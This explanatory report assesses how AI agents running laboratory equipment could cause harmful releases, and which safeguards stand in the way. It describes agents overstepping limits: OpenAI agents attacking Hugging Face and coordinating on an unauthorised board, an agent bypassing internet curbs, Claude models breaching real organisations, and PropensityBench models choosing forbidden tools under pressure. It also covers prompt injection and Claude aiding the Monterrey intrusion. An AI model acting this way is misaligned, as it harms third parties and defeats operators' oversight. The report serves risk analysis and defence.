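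### The Monterrey water utility

The best evidence from outside a test comes from a series of attacks in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations with the help of Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in the security of industrial control systems, to examine the part that concerned a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes more than 350 files, most of them malicious programs that AI had written.

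The attacker got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker had not asked Claude to look for control systems. Claude still found a server that passed data between the office network and the industrial equipment, recognised it as a gateway to critical infrastructure and recommended it as a target. Dragos says this happened within hours of the attacker gaining access, and that a person would normally take much longer.

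Claude then directed two rounds of automated login attempts, and all of them failed. The attacker moved on to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached the control system or even seen how the plant was running.

Dragos concluded that the AI models had brought no new capability specific to industrial systems. The methods were already public. The models wrote, tested and repaired the attacker's tools in hours instead of days or weeks, and supplied knowledge of industrial systems that the attacker apparently lacked. A person directed this attack, and Dragos said it had not seen attackers use AI to carry out autonomous attacks on industrial systems, a threat it thought public discussion had sometimes exaggerated.

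The Monterrey attack and the Booz Allen test were similar in most details. In both, the AI found the important equipment quickly and relied on familiar techniques. Unlike the Booz Allen test, the Monterrey attack failed at the last stage, which may be because the models were older, the login was better protected, or the attacker lost interest after two attempts. One real case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

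The security company Frenos found a similar gap between planning and access. Yeni Şafak reports that Frenos tested ten models on attacks against water and power systems, using simulated environments and information that the testers supplied. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in about 90% of attempts, compared with 36.2% for the best foreign open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and 5.2% for the best American open-weight model. But the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. A plan that wrongly assumes access fails at the same point as the Monterrey attack. Frenos sells security to the operators of such systems, so its figures warrant the same caution as Booz Allen's.

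For laboratories, the most worrying part of the Monterrey attack is that the control system became a target even though the attacker came for something else. A thief who breaks into a university's network to steal personal data may not know that the chemistry building has networked reactors, but an AI agent surveying the network could find them and recommend a closer look.

### Does separating networks keep an agent out?

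Network separation means arranging computers so that a break-in on one part of the network doesn't give access to the rest. The usual form is segmentation, in which firewalls divide the network into zones and allow only approved traffic between them. A stricter form is an air gap, where the protected network has no connection to the outside.

Segmentation delays an intruder, as it did in Booz Allen's tests, but it has to leave some openings because people want data to cross the boundary. The gateway at Monterrey existed to bring information from the plant into the office network. Laboratories need similar links so that scientists can see results at their desks and the sample database can exchange records with the instruments. An intruder might cross at any of these links.

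An air gap gives much stronger protection. *Cyber-biological convergence*, a review of security in biology, cites a report that the newest high-containment laboratories have networks cut off from public internet traffic. Air gaps can fail when people carry equipment or files across them, as the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme showed, but an AI agent working over the internet would need someone inside to help it cross one, knowingly or not.

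Older and smaller laboratories may have less protection. Crawford and colleagues note that laboratories that research dangerous pathogens are often part of a university or another large institution and may share its computer systems, so an incident anywhere in the institution could affect them. For example, malware on a student's laptop could spread to the laboratory's systems.

Some equipment can't be broken into over a network because it isn't connected to one. Crawford and colleagues reported in 2023 that most biological safety cabinets (ventilated enclosures in which people handle microbes) did not connect to the internet, and in many laboratories neither did freezers and incubators. But manufacturers were adding remote monitoring, and staff could already change the temperature of some storage equipment remotely. Remote monitoring is safer than remote control if the device can't accept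 commands over the same link. A laboratory can enforce this with a one-way connection, whose hardware lets data out and nothing in.

Laboratories that want leading AI models to run their experiments usually can't have a complete air gap, because most of these models run on their developers' servers and instructions have to come in from outside. A laboratory can instead put the agent and its instruments in a separate network zone, or run a less capable model on its own computers. Either option keeps the agent away from the building's ventilation, which doesn't need to share a network zone with the instruments.

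### Unusual instruments

A factory often has many copies of the same controller, and engineers around the world use the same manuals and standard commands. A laboratory often has instruments from a dozen makers, connected by custom software whose author, a former student, has left. An intruder who can operate a common industrial controller would not thereby know how to operate a particular peptide synthesiser.

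This obscurity probably gives some protection today, since even AutoDNA's agent could not write working code without descriptions of its instruments. Booz Allen's models also started without documents, but their targets were industrial products whose manuals and commands are widely available. The AI in the Monterrey attack researched the maker's documentation itself. An agent would find no published documentation for a home-made instrument.

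This protection has gaps. The Oxford screenshots showed Windows-based controls, and an intruder with access to a PC like that can use the manufacturer's program, with its labelled buttons, without learning the instrument's own communication protocol. The Carnegie Mellon pilot of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS) suggests that AI agents can use such programs too. Obscure equipment can also be old, since a laboratory may keep an expensive instrument for decades. Gaulin notes that engineers designed much of today's control equipment for reliability, without modern encryption or frequent security updates in mind.

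Standards such as MHS will remove much of the remaining obscurity, because the files that describe a machine to a permitted agent would be just as useful to an intruder that obtained them. Laboratories need not avoid such standards for this reason, but they should stop relying on obscurity as a defence and should protect the files as carefully as passwords.

The contents of the equipment stay obscure for longer than how it works, because an outsider who gained access to a well-documented heater would still have to find out or guess what was in the vessel.

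### An agent that is already inside

AISI gave its models access to the target network at the start, so the results overstate how well an attacker would do from the internet. That starting point is accurate for an agent that a laboratory has installed, because the agent already has a working account on the laboratory's network and staff expect it to send commands overnight.

How far an agent could go depends largely on its tools. At Ginkgo, GPT-5 filled in a form for protein recipes, which had no field for controlling the door locks. AutoDNA's agents write their own code, and code that can send a message to a heater can often send one to another device on the same network, unless a firewall or the account's permissions prevent it. An agent that can search for connected machines, like Tetsuwan's, doesn't need to hack anything to reach equipment that staff left unsecured.

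The intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows that agents sometimes leave their assigned systems without being told to. Laboratories therefore can't rely on instructions alone to keep an agent on its own instruments. They need controls that work even if the agent tries to leave, such as an account that can access only the devices the agent needs and a network zone that contains only those devices.

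The probability of the first link, reaching the equipment, can therefore vary greatly within a single building. An installed agent that can run code may be almost certain to reach an unprotected instrument on the same network, but it might have almost no chance of reaching a ventilation controller behind an air gap. An outside agent has to get into the institution's network first, but if that network has no internal barriers, it could soon be in nearly the same position as an installed agent.

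## Why would an AI agent send a harmful command?

An AI agent might send a harmful command because it made a mistake, because an outsider planted instructions in something it read, because it went beyond what its operators allowed in pursuit of a goal, or because a person ordered it to. In laboratories, mistakes are probably the most common cause. The best evidence from real events is of agents exceeding their permissions. During tests in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, though no public account suggests any of them was trying to hurt people.

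### Mistakes

The plate that GPT-5 overfilled at Ginkgo and the bubbles that Claude caused at Genentech did no harm because the equipment held nothing dangerous. Researchers have mostly used written questions and photographs to test whether a model would notice a real hazard, because testing with real hazards would be dangerous.

LabSafety Bench tests whether models know what can go wrong in a laboratory. It has 765 multiple-choice questions based on US workplace safety rules, plus 3,128 open-ended questions that ask the model to list the hazards in one of 404 written laboratory scenarios or predict what an unsafe action would lead to. The 19 models in the study, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o, did fairly well on the multiple-choice questions, but none scored above 70% on listing hazards. The hazard-listing score matters more for an agent, because an agent in a real laboratory has to recognize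 hazards without a set of answers to choose from.

A written scenario also supplies facts that an agent would have to gather for itself. Knowing that a solvent is flammable is little help to an agent that hasn't noticed the open bottle. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on images from a robot's head, torso and wrist cameras. The robot stood at a workbench, a sink or a fume hood (a ventilated enclosure for work with harmful vapours). The 164 tasks ranged from picking up a single object to moving around the laboratory, and from harmless to highly dangerous. The correct response was to stop and alert someone if the hazard was moderate, and to refuse if it was among the most serious.

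The models answered 1,439 multiple-choice questions. In a second part, they wrote their own answers, identifying what was unsafe, explaining what might happen and planning the steps. Sun and colleagues combined the results of the second part into a safety score out of 100. They tested more than 30 models, and the table shows six of them beside people with relevant training.

| | Multiple choice (%) | Safety score | Underestimated the danger in moderate- and high-risk tasks (%) |
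|---|---|---|---|
| Trained people | 92.0 | 87.3 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 | 41.7 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 53.7 | 32.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.6 | 39.9 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.9 | 52.5 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.1 | 52.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 74.9 | 48.6 | 34.3 |

The safety score probably makes the models look worse than they are. It partly measures how closely a model's list of hazards matches the experts' list, so a model loses marks for naming a hazard the experts left out. The last column is more useful here, because an agent that underestimates a danger is likely to carry on. Even the best of these models underestimated dangers about four times as often as trained people.

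Newer models had better safety scores than their predecessors, but the results for dangerous tasks were mixed. Gemini 3 Flash underestimated the danger far less often than Gemini 2.5 Flash, while GPT-5.2 did slightly worse than the much older GPT-4o. The percentages are consistent with a set of 70 tasks. If there were 70, the two OpenAI models differed by only three tasks, which may well be chance.

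The models also focused mostly on opaque, high-contrast objects and tended to miss transparent containers, which is a weakness in a chemistry laboratory, where most of the liquids are in glass. When Sun and colleagues removed the written safety rules from the models' instructions, safety performance fell substantially. A laboratory can therefore reduce the risk a little by giving its agent clear rules, but the table shows that many errors remain even with rules in place.

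A more recent test, *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers a different skill, deciding what to do next when an experiment changes. Its 756 questions are based on real laboratory records in organic synthesis and materials science. For each one, the model receives an image or measurement and an account of what has happened so far, and must make a judgement. The eight models tested, all current in 2026, scored between 28.8% and 45.8%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, followed by GPT-5.5 at 43.6%.

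People also scored low on these questions. On a subset of 100, five participants with PhD-level training averaged 45.9% and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% on the same subset. The best models therefore did about as well as the PhD group, though ten people is a small sample.

The models did worst on the work that follows a reaction, such as separating and purifying the product, where the right action depends on what happened in earlier steps. Li and colleagues examined the errors of the three best models and mostly found misread evidence and decisions that conflicted with the evidence. An agent that misreads the state of a flask could choose a harmful next step, although *LabOPBench* isn't a safety test and many wrong answers would only waste a sample.

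Newer models therefore seem to make fewer mistakes, but not reliably fewer dangerous ones. None of these tests includes GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, so the best models may now score higher than the published results.

Even a low error rate can matter when an agent sends thousands of commands. AutoDNA's data-storage experiment took 11,382 equipment operations. At a hypothetical rate of one serious error per 10,000 operations, an experiment of that length would have about a 68% chance of containing at least one. Most such errors would still be harmless, because they wouldn't be chosen to cause harm.

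### Instructions planted by an outsider

An outsider can sometimes control an agent by placing instructions where the agent will read them, without breaking into anything. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one body of text, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) explains that current models do not reliably separate the two. If a document contains a sentence that reads like an order, the model may therefore follow it.

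Laboratory agents read scientific papers, suppliers' documents, instrument manuals and shared notes written by other people. An outsider who could alter one of these might get an agent to use its own permission on the outsider's behalf. The outsider would then not need separate access to the equipment, which is the first link in the chain. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of agent security, *From Thinker to Society*, that an agent with long-term memory may store a planted instruction and act on it much later. Staff who checked only that day's inputs would not find the cause.

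How often planted instructions succeed depends on the model and the set-up. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* cites a test of 1,054 cases, in which they worked against a GPT-4 agent about a quarter of the time. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and developers have since trained models to resist such instructions. The review concludes that the defences reduce the risk but don't provide a general solution. The strongest guarantees come from restricting which actions the agent can take, whatever it has read, but this also makes the agent less flexible.

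Simulated chemistry and materials agents have the same weakness. In *ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench*, Yao, Gao and colleagues (2026) manipulated them into writing hazardous procedures in 25.6% of runs. The tests used no laboratory equipment.

Other researchers have tested robots. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes attacks on robot-planning agents in a simulated kitchen. Crisis Response Journal reports that a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, studied text on signs and other objects that a robot sees through its cameras. In the team's physical trials, printed text was enough to override a robot's decisions about where to go, according to Rocking Robots' *Misleading environmental text poses security risks for AI-enabled robots, researchers find*.

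Nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated the same attack on laboratory equipment. The attack would probably work on some set-ups, because the weakness is in the language model and some laboratories use the same models to run equipment. Causing a release this way would be much harder, because an outsider usually wouldn't know what the equipment held that day. Someone who knew the laboratory well would have a better chance, and so might someone who could read the agent's replies.

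### Goals pursued beyond what was allowed

An agent can also knowingly cross a limit because the limit blocks its task. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025), a study co-led by computer scientists at the University of Maryland, measured how often models do this under pressure.

Each of the 979 scenarios gives the model a role, a task and two simulated tools that should both complete the task. One tool is safe. The instructions forbid the other and explain the damage it would do. But the safe tool always fails, and the error message shows that the fault is elsewhere in the system and that the model can't fix it. Up to 12 messages, apparently from increasingly senior people, then increase the pressure. They might bring a deadline closer, warn of financial losses or threaten to replace the model. The researchers combined each scenario with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874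 tasks.

On average, the 12 models chose the harmful tool in 18.6% of cases before any pressure messages and in 46.9% by the end. Under pressure, the figure ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When asked directly, the models acknowledged in over 99% of scenarios that they weren't allowed to use the harmful tool, so ignorance of the rules wasn't the reason they chose it.

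When the researchers gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but left its function and the warnings unchanged, the average rose from 46.9% to 64.2%. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. This is worrying for laboratories, where nearly every function has a harmless name. For example, "set temperature" is the same function whether the new temperature is safe or not.

The University of Maryland's *Study: Future AI Needs Stronger Safeguards*, a news article about research by Sehwag and colleagues, gives the hypothetical example of an agent running a chemical plant. To meet a sales quota, the agent overrides temperature warnings, overheats a reactor and leaks poisonous gas into the neighbourhood. The researchers did not connect a model to a plant, and their chemical scenarios are mostly about making, obtaining or concealing dangerous substances rather than running equipment.

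There are good reasons to think the study overstates how readily agents would use harmful tools in real work. A model in these scenarios has no safe way to finish the task. It can give up, as GPT-4o did at about half of the pressure levels, but then it just receives the next message. A single use of the harmful tool in as many as 156 turns counts as a failure. A laboratory agent with a broken heater usually has better options, such as finding another heater or leaving a message for a technician. QuEra's agent was overcautious, which is the opposite of what the study would suggest. Models may also recognise an artificial dilemma as a test and treat it as a kind of fiction.

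Some of this criticism goes too far. Laboratory equipment does fail repeatedly, unattended runs do have deadlines, and a technician may not answer at three in the morning. Even if the absolute figures are too high, the models can still be compared, because all 12 faced the same artificial choices. One failed more than seven times as often as another, so a laboratory's choice of model could matter a good deal. Choosing the most capable one wouldn't necessarily help, since general ability was almost unrelated to how often a model chose the harmful tool.

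### The 2026 incidents

Agents have since exceeded their permission in real systems, where nobody had designed the choice for them, and this is the stronger reply to the objection.

The largest known case is the attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI found that a large group of those agents had probably carried it out. The following month, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack.

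Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for what seems to have been a minor reason. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers seemed less important. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

Anthropic disclosed incidents of its own on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. The agents were probably continuing the exercise against targets that turned out to be real, which would make these cases partly mistakes. Anthropic halted its external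 hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, it disclosed a fourth incident.

*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent bypassed a restriction on its internet access on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI stopped the affected training run, then paused other work in which its most capable models used tools.

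A simulation by the UK's AISI suggests that newer models may overreach more. AISI tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's filters for hacking requests switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack, meaning an attack through software that other organisations rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and their targets were outside the limits of the task. Completed attacks matter most to a potential victim, but these figures combine a model's tendency to exceed its limits with its ability to succeed. GPT-5.6 Sol may have attempted more attacks than it completed.

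The real incidents show that agents exceed their limits outside artificial dilemmas too, and that even the developers, who know their models best, failed to contain this behaviour. They don't show how often it happens, because OpenAI and Anthropic run enormous numbers of tests and the handful of known breaches could be a tiny fraction of them. Most of the breaches also happened during hacking exercises, in which agents had the tools and encouragement to break into systems, whereas an agent whose job is to measure proteins has neither.

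### Exceeding permission and intending harm

None of the published accounts of these incidents describes an agent reaching a pump, heater, ventilation system or any other physical equipment. The known consequences were intrusions, unwanted software and a lot of cleanup work. In Booz Allen's test, an AI model did move a robot arm, but the arm was on an isolated network built for the test.

The agents' apparent goals don't point towards physical harm either. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get information about a scoring program, and the agent that escaped its internet restriction was trying to consult a chatbot. In both cases, the agents treated a boundary as an obstacle to their task, which isn't evidence that they intended to injure anyone. There seems to be no public case of an AI agent trying to cause physical harm on its own initiative outside a test.

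The agent's goal affects how likely a release is. An agent trying to cause one would look for the most hazardous material in the building and persist if a barrier stopped it. An agent trying only to finish its experiment would cause a release as a side effect, and only if its shortcut happened to involve something dangerous. For example, it might raise a limit that kept interrupting a run, without considering why the limit was there. In most laboratories, that would only ruin the experiment.

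An agent can be persistent without wanting to cause harm. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days and involved hundreds of agents, even though its goal seems too minor to justify that effort. This persistence makes overreach more dangerous than an ordinary mistake. A simple error usually ends when the software rejects the command, but an agent that treats a safety limit as an obstacle may look for a way around it. The two can overlap, as when the Genentech agent misunderstood a physical fault and kept retrying.

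### A person's order

A person who wanted to cause a release could tell an agent to do it. The attempt could fail before a command reached the laboratory's own safeguards, because the model refused or because the person lacked access to a suitable model or to the equipment.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, with uneven results. *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) lists scores for leading models in November 2025, on a scale where 1 is best. On SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, every model scored at least 0.92. On HarmBench, a harder test of the same ability, GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.92, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47 and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.40. If one model refused a person's request, that person could try another.

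The Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* reports the same pattern in AI-controlled robots. The robots easily rejected openly malicious commands, but researchers could defeat these refusals with text alone, and then got several robots to do hazardous things.

Models probably refuse harmful commands less reliably in laboratories than these scores suggest, because those commands often look routine. A request to warm a vessel or move a bottle is much harder to recognise as harmful than a request to poison a building, and the effect of tool names in *PropensityBench* suggests that models rely heavily on surface cues. To refuse for the right reason, a model would need to know what the container held and what the command would cause. *LABSHIELD* tested roughly this ability, and the models often failed.

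Access limits don't depend on the model's judgement. A developer can reserve its most dangerous capabilities for customers it has checked. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get GPT-6 Astra's full hacking abilities. A developer can also close the account of someone who misuses a model, though usually only after noticing the misuse. Neither measure works for open-weight models, which users can run on their own computers and retrain to stop refusing. But those models did much worse than the best commercial ones in the Frenos tests, so access limits still had some value in 2026.

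The laboratory can also limit who may give its agent instructions and what each person may ask for. These limits do little against a trusted employee, but an employee who can order an agent to overheat a reactor can usually overheat it without the agent. The agent therefore adds fairly little to the danger, apart from making it easier to act remotely or to blame a software error.

An agent would help an outsider much more, by supplying skills the person lacked, as Claude did for the attacker who targeted the Monterrey water utility. Any refusals the attacker met did not prevent the attempt.

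## What stands between a harmful command and an accident?

A harmful command usually has to get past several safeguards before it hurts anyone. Software may reject it, the machine may have built-in limits, a cut-out may switch off the power, and the vessel may hold too little material to matter. The physical safeguards can be trusted more than the software ones because an agent can't change them over a network. In tests, the software checks have caught clumsy or impossible requests, but nobody seems to have published a test on real laboratory equipment against an agent trying to get past them.

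The table lists the main safeguards, roughly in the order a command would meet them.

| Safeguard | What it does | Can a network command change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Command check | Rejects requests outside an approved list or range | Yes, from the computer that runs the check |
| Simulation | Tries the plan on a virtual copy of the laboratory | Yes, from the computer that runs the simulation |
| Safety filter | Weakens a command that would take the equipment past a limit | Depends on where the filter runs |
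| Device limits | Stop the machine from accepting extreme settings | Sometimes |
| Hardwired interlock | Cuts power or blocks movement in unsafe conditions | No |
| Pressure relief | Opens at a set pressure | No |
| Fume hood | Draws vapour away from the person using it | Sometimes, through the fan |
| Small volumes and separate storage | Limit what can escape or mix | No |
| People | Load materials, notice faults and stop runs | No, but false readings can mislead them |

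### Checks on commands

The simplest check compares each command with a list of what is allowed. *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that connects AI agents to laboratory machines. Before passing on a command, the software checks that the command exists, that all the inputs are there and of the right type, and that the values are within an allowed range. The agent can use only commands that engineers have reviewed, and it can't rewrite a machine's control code during an experiment. Between experiments, an agent may help write new control code, so the protection depends on how well that code is reviewed.

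A temperature within the machine's range may still be wrong for the sample, so a range check alone isn't enough. *LabEvolver* (2026) therefore also checks whether a request fits the experiment's current stage and whether it is physically possible at that moment. For example, its software won't let a robot arm pick up a pH meter while the arm is still holding a test tube. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) similarly traces many safety risks to software that acts without checking the current state of the machines. Even a correctly specified instruction to hand over a vessel may lead to a burn if the vessel hasn't cooled.

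The best record of such checks in real use comes from the chemical-analysis set-up of Liu and colleagues in Toronto. The agent called its software tools 465 times in the main campaign, and the checks refused or postponed 12 of those requests:

- three repeated an identical request
- three concerned samples that were already in the queue
- two clashed with another session that was using the instrument
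- two tried to set up a campaign that already existed
- one arrived when the queue was full
- one came before the researcher had given the agent permission to run the instrument

Each time, the software returned a reason for the refusal and the agent changed its approach. None of the 12 requests would have hurt anyone. The agent never requested an unapproved measurement method, so the campaign didn't show whether the software would block one. Nobody used the emergency stop either. Liu and colleagues point out that their checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is chemically hazardous.

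The limits had two weaknesses. First, the agent drafted them, including the number of measurements and the samples it could use, and a researcher approved them. An agent that misunderstood a hazard would probably write the same misunderstanding into the limits, leaving the reviewer as the only independent check. Second, the cap on measurements could be changed without going through the approval step. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so when the researcher later raised the cap from 20 to 30, the new number went directly into the campaign's record. The change was harmless, but it shows that the cap was a number in a database that anyone with the right access could change.

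Laboratories have many written safety rules, and some researchers are trying to turn them into automatic checks. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate rules from manuals and chemical safety statements into conditions that a program can test before a robot moves. In a simulated laboratory, the rate of unsafe events was 39.5% when an untrained version of the model translated the rules and 23.8% with the full system. The improvement is useful, but the rate is still far too high for work with anything dangerous. This may be partly because the full system exactly matched the human annotators' condition for only 23.1% of the rules. A badly translated rule can be worse than no rule, because staff may believe it is protecting them.

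### Trying the experiment in simulation

Software can also simulate an experiment before any machine moves. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system called VERID, which keeps a virtual copy of the laboratory (a "digital twin") and updates it as the real machines work. Before each stage of an experiment, VERID runs the agent's program on the copy. If the program fails there, the real machines don't receive it.

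In one test, the agent planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once. The simulator rejected the move because the tips spanned 72.0 mm and the trough was only 71.2 mm long, so the agent used seven tips instead. This prevented a small accident, because a robot following the original plan would have hit the wall of the trough.

VERID's simulator tracks where each liquid is and how much is left, but it doesn't predict everything a liquid will do, so it couldn't prevent problems that nobody had modelled. In one experiment, dense dye settled at the bottom of the wells, so each transfer carried over nearly 70% of the dye instead of the intended 50%. In another, a film of liquid inside the pipette tips added about 40% to the dose. With dye, these errors only spoiled measurements. The simulation would also have approved the transfer if the liquid had been a reactive chemical, and an unnoticed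 40% excess of that could be dangerous.

VERID also has rules against hazardous combinations of chemicals. All three published case studies used food colouring and water, so none tested those rules on a hazardous combination.

### Safe-SDL's safety filter

An experiment can pass every check and still go wrong once it has started. A safety filter deals with this by repeatedly reading the state of the equipment and adjusting any command that would take the equipment past a limit. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety design for self-driving laboratories from a group of Chinese research institutions, includes such a filter, based on a mathematical method called a control barrier function.

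The method starts with a safety margin, which is positive when the equipment is safe and zero at the limit. For a vessel that must stay at or below 80 °C, the margin could be 80 minus the current temperature. The filter then lets the margin shrink by no more than a fixed fraction of itself per minute. For temperature, this becomes:

maximum heating rate = rate constant × (limit − current temperature)

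Suppose the rate constant is 0.1 per minute and the thermometer reads 70 °C. The maximum heating rate is then 0.1 × (80 − 70), or 1 °C per minute. It falls as the liquid gets hotter:

| Reading (°C) | Fastest heating allowed (°C per minute) |
|---|---|
| 70 | 1.0 |
| 75 | 0.5 |
| 79 | 0.1 |
| 80 | 0 |

If the agent asks for 3 °C per minute when the liquid is at 70 °C, the filter reduces this to 1 °C per minute, but it would leave a request for 0.5 °C per minute unchanged. The filter always chooses the permitted command closest to the one requested, so that it interferes with the experiment as little as possible. An agent that always requested the maximum rate would bring the liquid from 70 °C to about 76.3 °C after 10 minutes and 79.5 °C after 30 minutes. The temperature would keep approaching 80 °C without passing it.

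The calculation has to include heat from the reaction itself. If the reaction is warming the liquid by 2 °C per minute at 70 °C, switching off the heater isn't enough, and the filter must also turn on enough cooling to offset at least 1 °C per minute of that warming. If the cooling system is too weak to do that, no available command satisfies the rule and the guarantee no longer holds. This limitation is serious in chemistry because a runaway reaction produces heat faster as it gets hotter. The designers need to know roughly how much heat a reaction can produce and set the limit low enough that the cooling system can remove that heat.

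The guarantee also depends on accurate readings. If the thermometer reads 10 °C too low, the same filter will let the liquid approach 90 °C. If the reading sticks at 70 °C, the filter will keep allowing the liquid to heat by 1 °C per minute, however hot it becomes. An ordinary filter can't guarantee safety when an attacker falsifies sensor data. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) derives special conditions for guaranteeing safety during such an attack, but only for systems that follow a fairly simple kind of mathematical model.

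*Safe-SDL* recommends comparing different kinds of sensor before any critical step, which would catch many false readings. But even a sensor that works perfectly can mislead. *Safe-SDL* describes an automated system that made a by-product with the same mass as the intended chemical. Its instrument identified chemicals by mass and couldn't distinguish the two, so the system continued to the next steps with the wrong mixture. The experiment failed, but there was no immediate danger.

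Finally, the agent must not be able to alter the filter. If an agent could raise the limit from 80 °C to 180 °C, the filter would enforce the wrong limit. *Safe-SDL* is inconsistent about how to prevent this. Its text puts the filter on dedicated hardware, separate from the higher-level software, but its main diagram shows the filter in the same layer as the command checks and the simulation. The arrangement in the text is much safer, because one break-in might disable all three in a laboratory that followed the diagram.

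### What has Safe-SDL tested?

*Safe-SDL* is mostly a proposal, and it reports no experiment of its own that measured how often the filter stops unsafe commands. Its evidence is mostly a discussion of other groups' systems that use similar ideas, and results from LabSafety Bench, on which AI models often missed hazards. The LabSafety Bench results are a good reason to have safeguards, but they don't show that the ones proposed here work.

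The closest thing to a test is a case from UniLabOS, a chemistry platform. An agent proposed a step that a simulation predicted would heat a reactor to 300 °C. The software rejected the step and suggested a slower approach. The agent then spread it over 30 minutes, and the temperature stayed within limits. *Safe-SDL* presents this as a real intervention but doesn't name the laboratory or give a date. The simulation also caught the problem before any equipment moved, so the case is little evidence of how well the software would have worked during a real reaction.

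Version 1.0 of *Safe-SDL* leaves results from real deployments to later versions. In October 2026, *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with some of the same researchers, still called Safe-SDL a proposed system and listed hardware safety tests as future work. The idea is sound, since control barrier functions are well established in robotics, but it lacks evidence from working laboratories, where sensors drift and nobody has a complete model of the chemistry.

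*Safe-SDL* also lists incidents that automated laboratories have reported: reactions that overheated under conditions an AI system had recommended, robot collisions, mix-ups of materials, and departures from procedure that compromised containment in biology experiments. The list gives no dates, places or references, so we can't tell whether anything escaped or how much control the AI had. If the list is accurate, small failures may be happening without reaching the news.

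### Barriers outside the software

Most laboratory machines have built-in limits. A heater's controller may ignore any setting above a maximum, even if the agent's software has approved it. This helps against mistakes, but the maximum is usually meant to protect the heater rather than the particular sample inside it. Users can change the limits on some machines through a settings menu or a software update, and an intruder might be able to do the same.

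A hardwired interlock avoids that problem. The over-temperature cut-out on a water bath is one, and the lock that keeps a centrifuge's lid closed while the rotor spins often is too. A good interlock has its own sensor and circuit, so a false reading on the network doesn't affect it. The main risks are that it breaks unnoticed or that staff bypass it because it keeps interrupting their work. A broken cut-out looks the same as a working one until it's needed, so staff have to test it regularly.

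Pressure relief is simpler still. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, and a rupture disc is a thin sheet, usually metal, that bursts at a set pressure. *Safe-SDL* describes these devices as the last protection for high-pressure equipment because they work even if the whole control system fails. They prevent an explosion by letting some of the contents out, which causes a release if the outlet leads into the room. A laboratory that handles toxic materials therefore needs to connect the outlet to something that can catch or treat what comes out.

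A fume hood protects the person working at it by drawing air in through the front opening and sending it out through a duct, usually to the roof. It handles small spills and slow leaks well, but a sudden large release can overwhelm it. Without a suitable filter, it releases the vapour outdoors, much diluted but not destroyed. If the building automation system controls the fan that drives the airflow, an intruder who reached that system might be able to stop the fan. A simple airflow alarm on the hood would still warn the person standing there, provided that it didn't depend on the same system.

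Other safeguards limit the hazard itself, so a failure does less harm. In the Toronto experiment, each reaction contained only about 0.2 milligrams of the main starting material. Small volumes also lose heat quickly. A vessel ten times larger in every dimension holds 1,000 times as much liquid but has only 100 times the surface through which to lose heat, so a reaction that is harmless in a small well can overheat in a large flask.

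Separate storage offers similar protection. A robot can mix only what is within its reach, so an agent can't combine two chemicals if one is in a locked cabinet down the corridor. Keeping a larger stock beside the robot weakens this protection. Keeping only a day's supply there, and never putting incompatible chemicals on the same machine, would prevent many of the worst possible outcomes at little cost.

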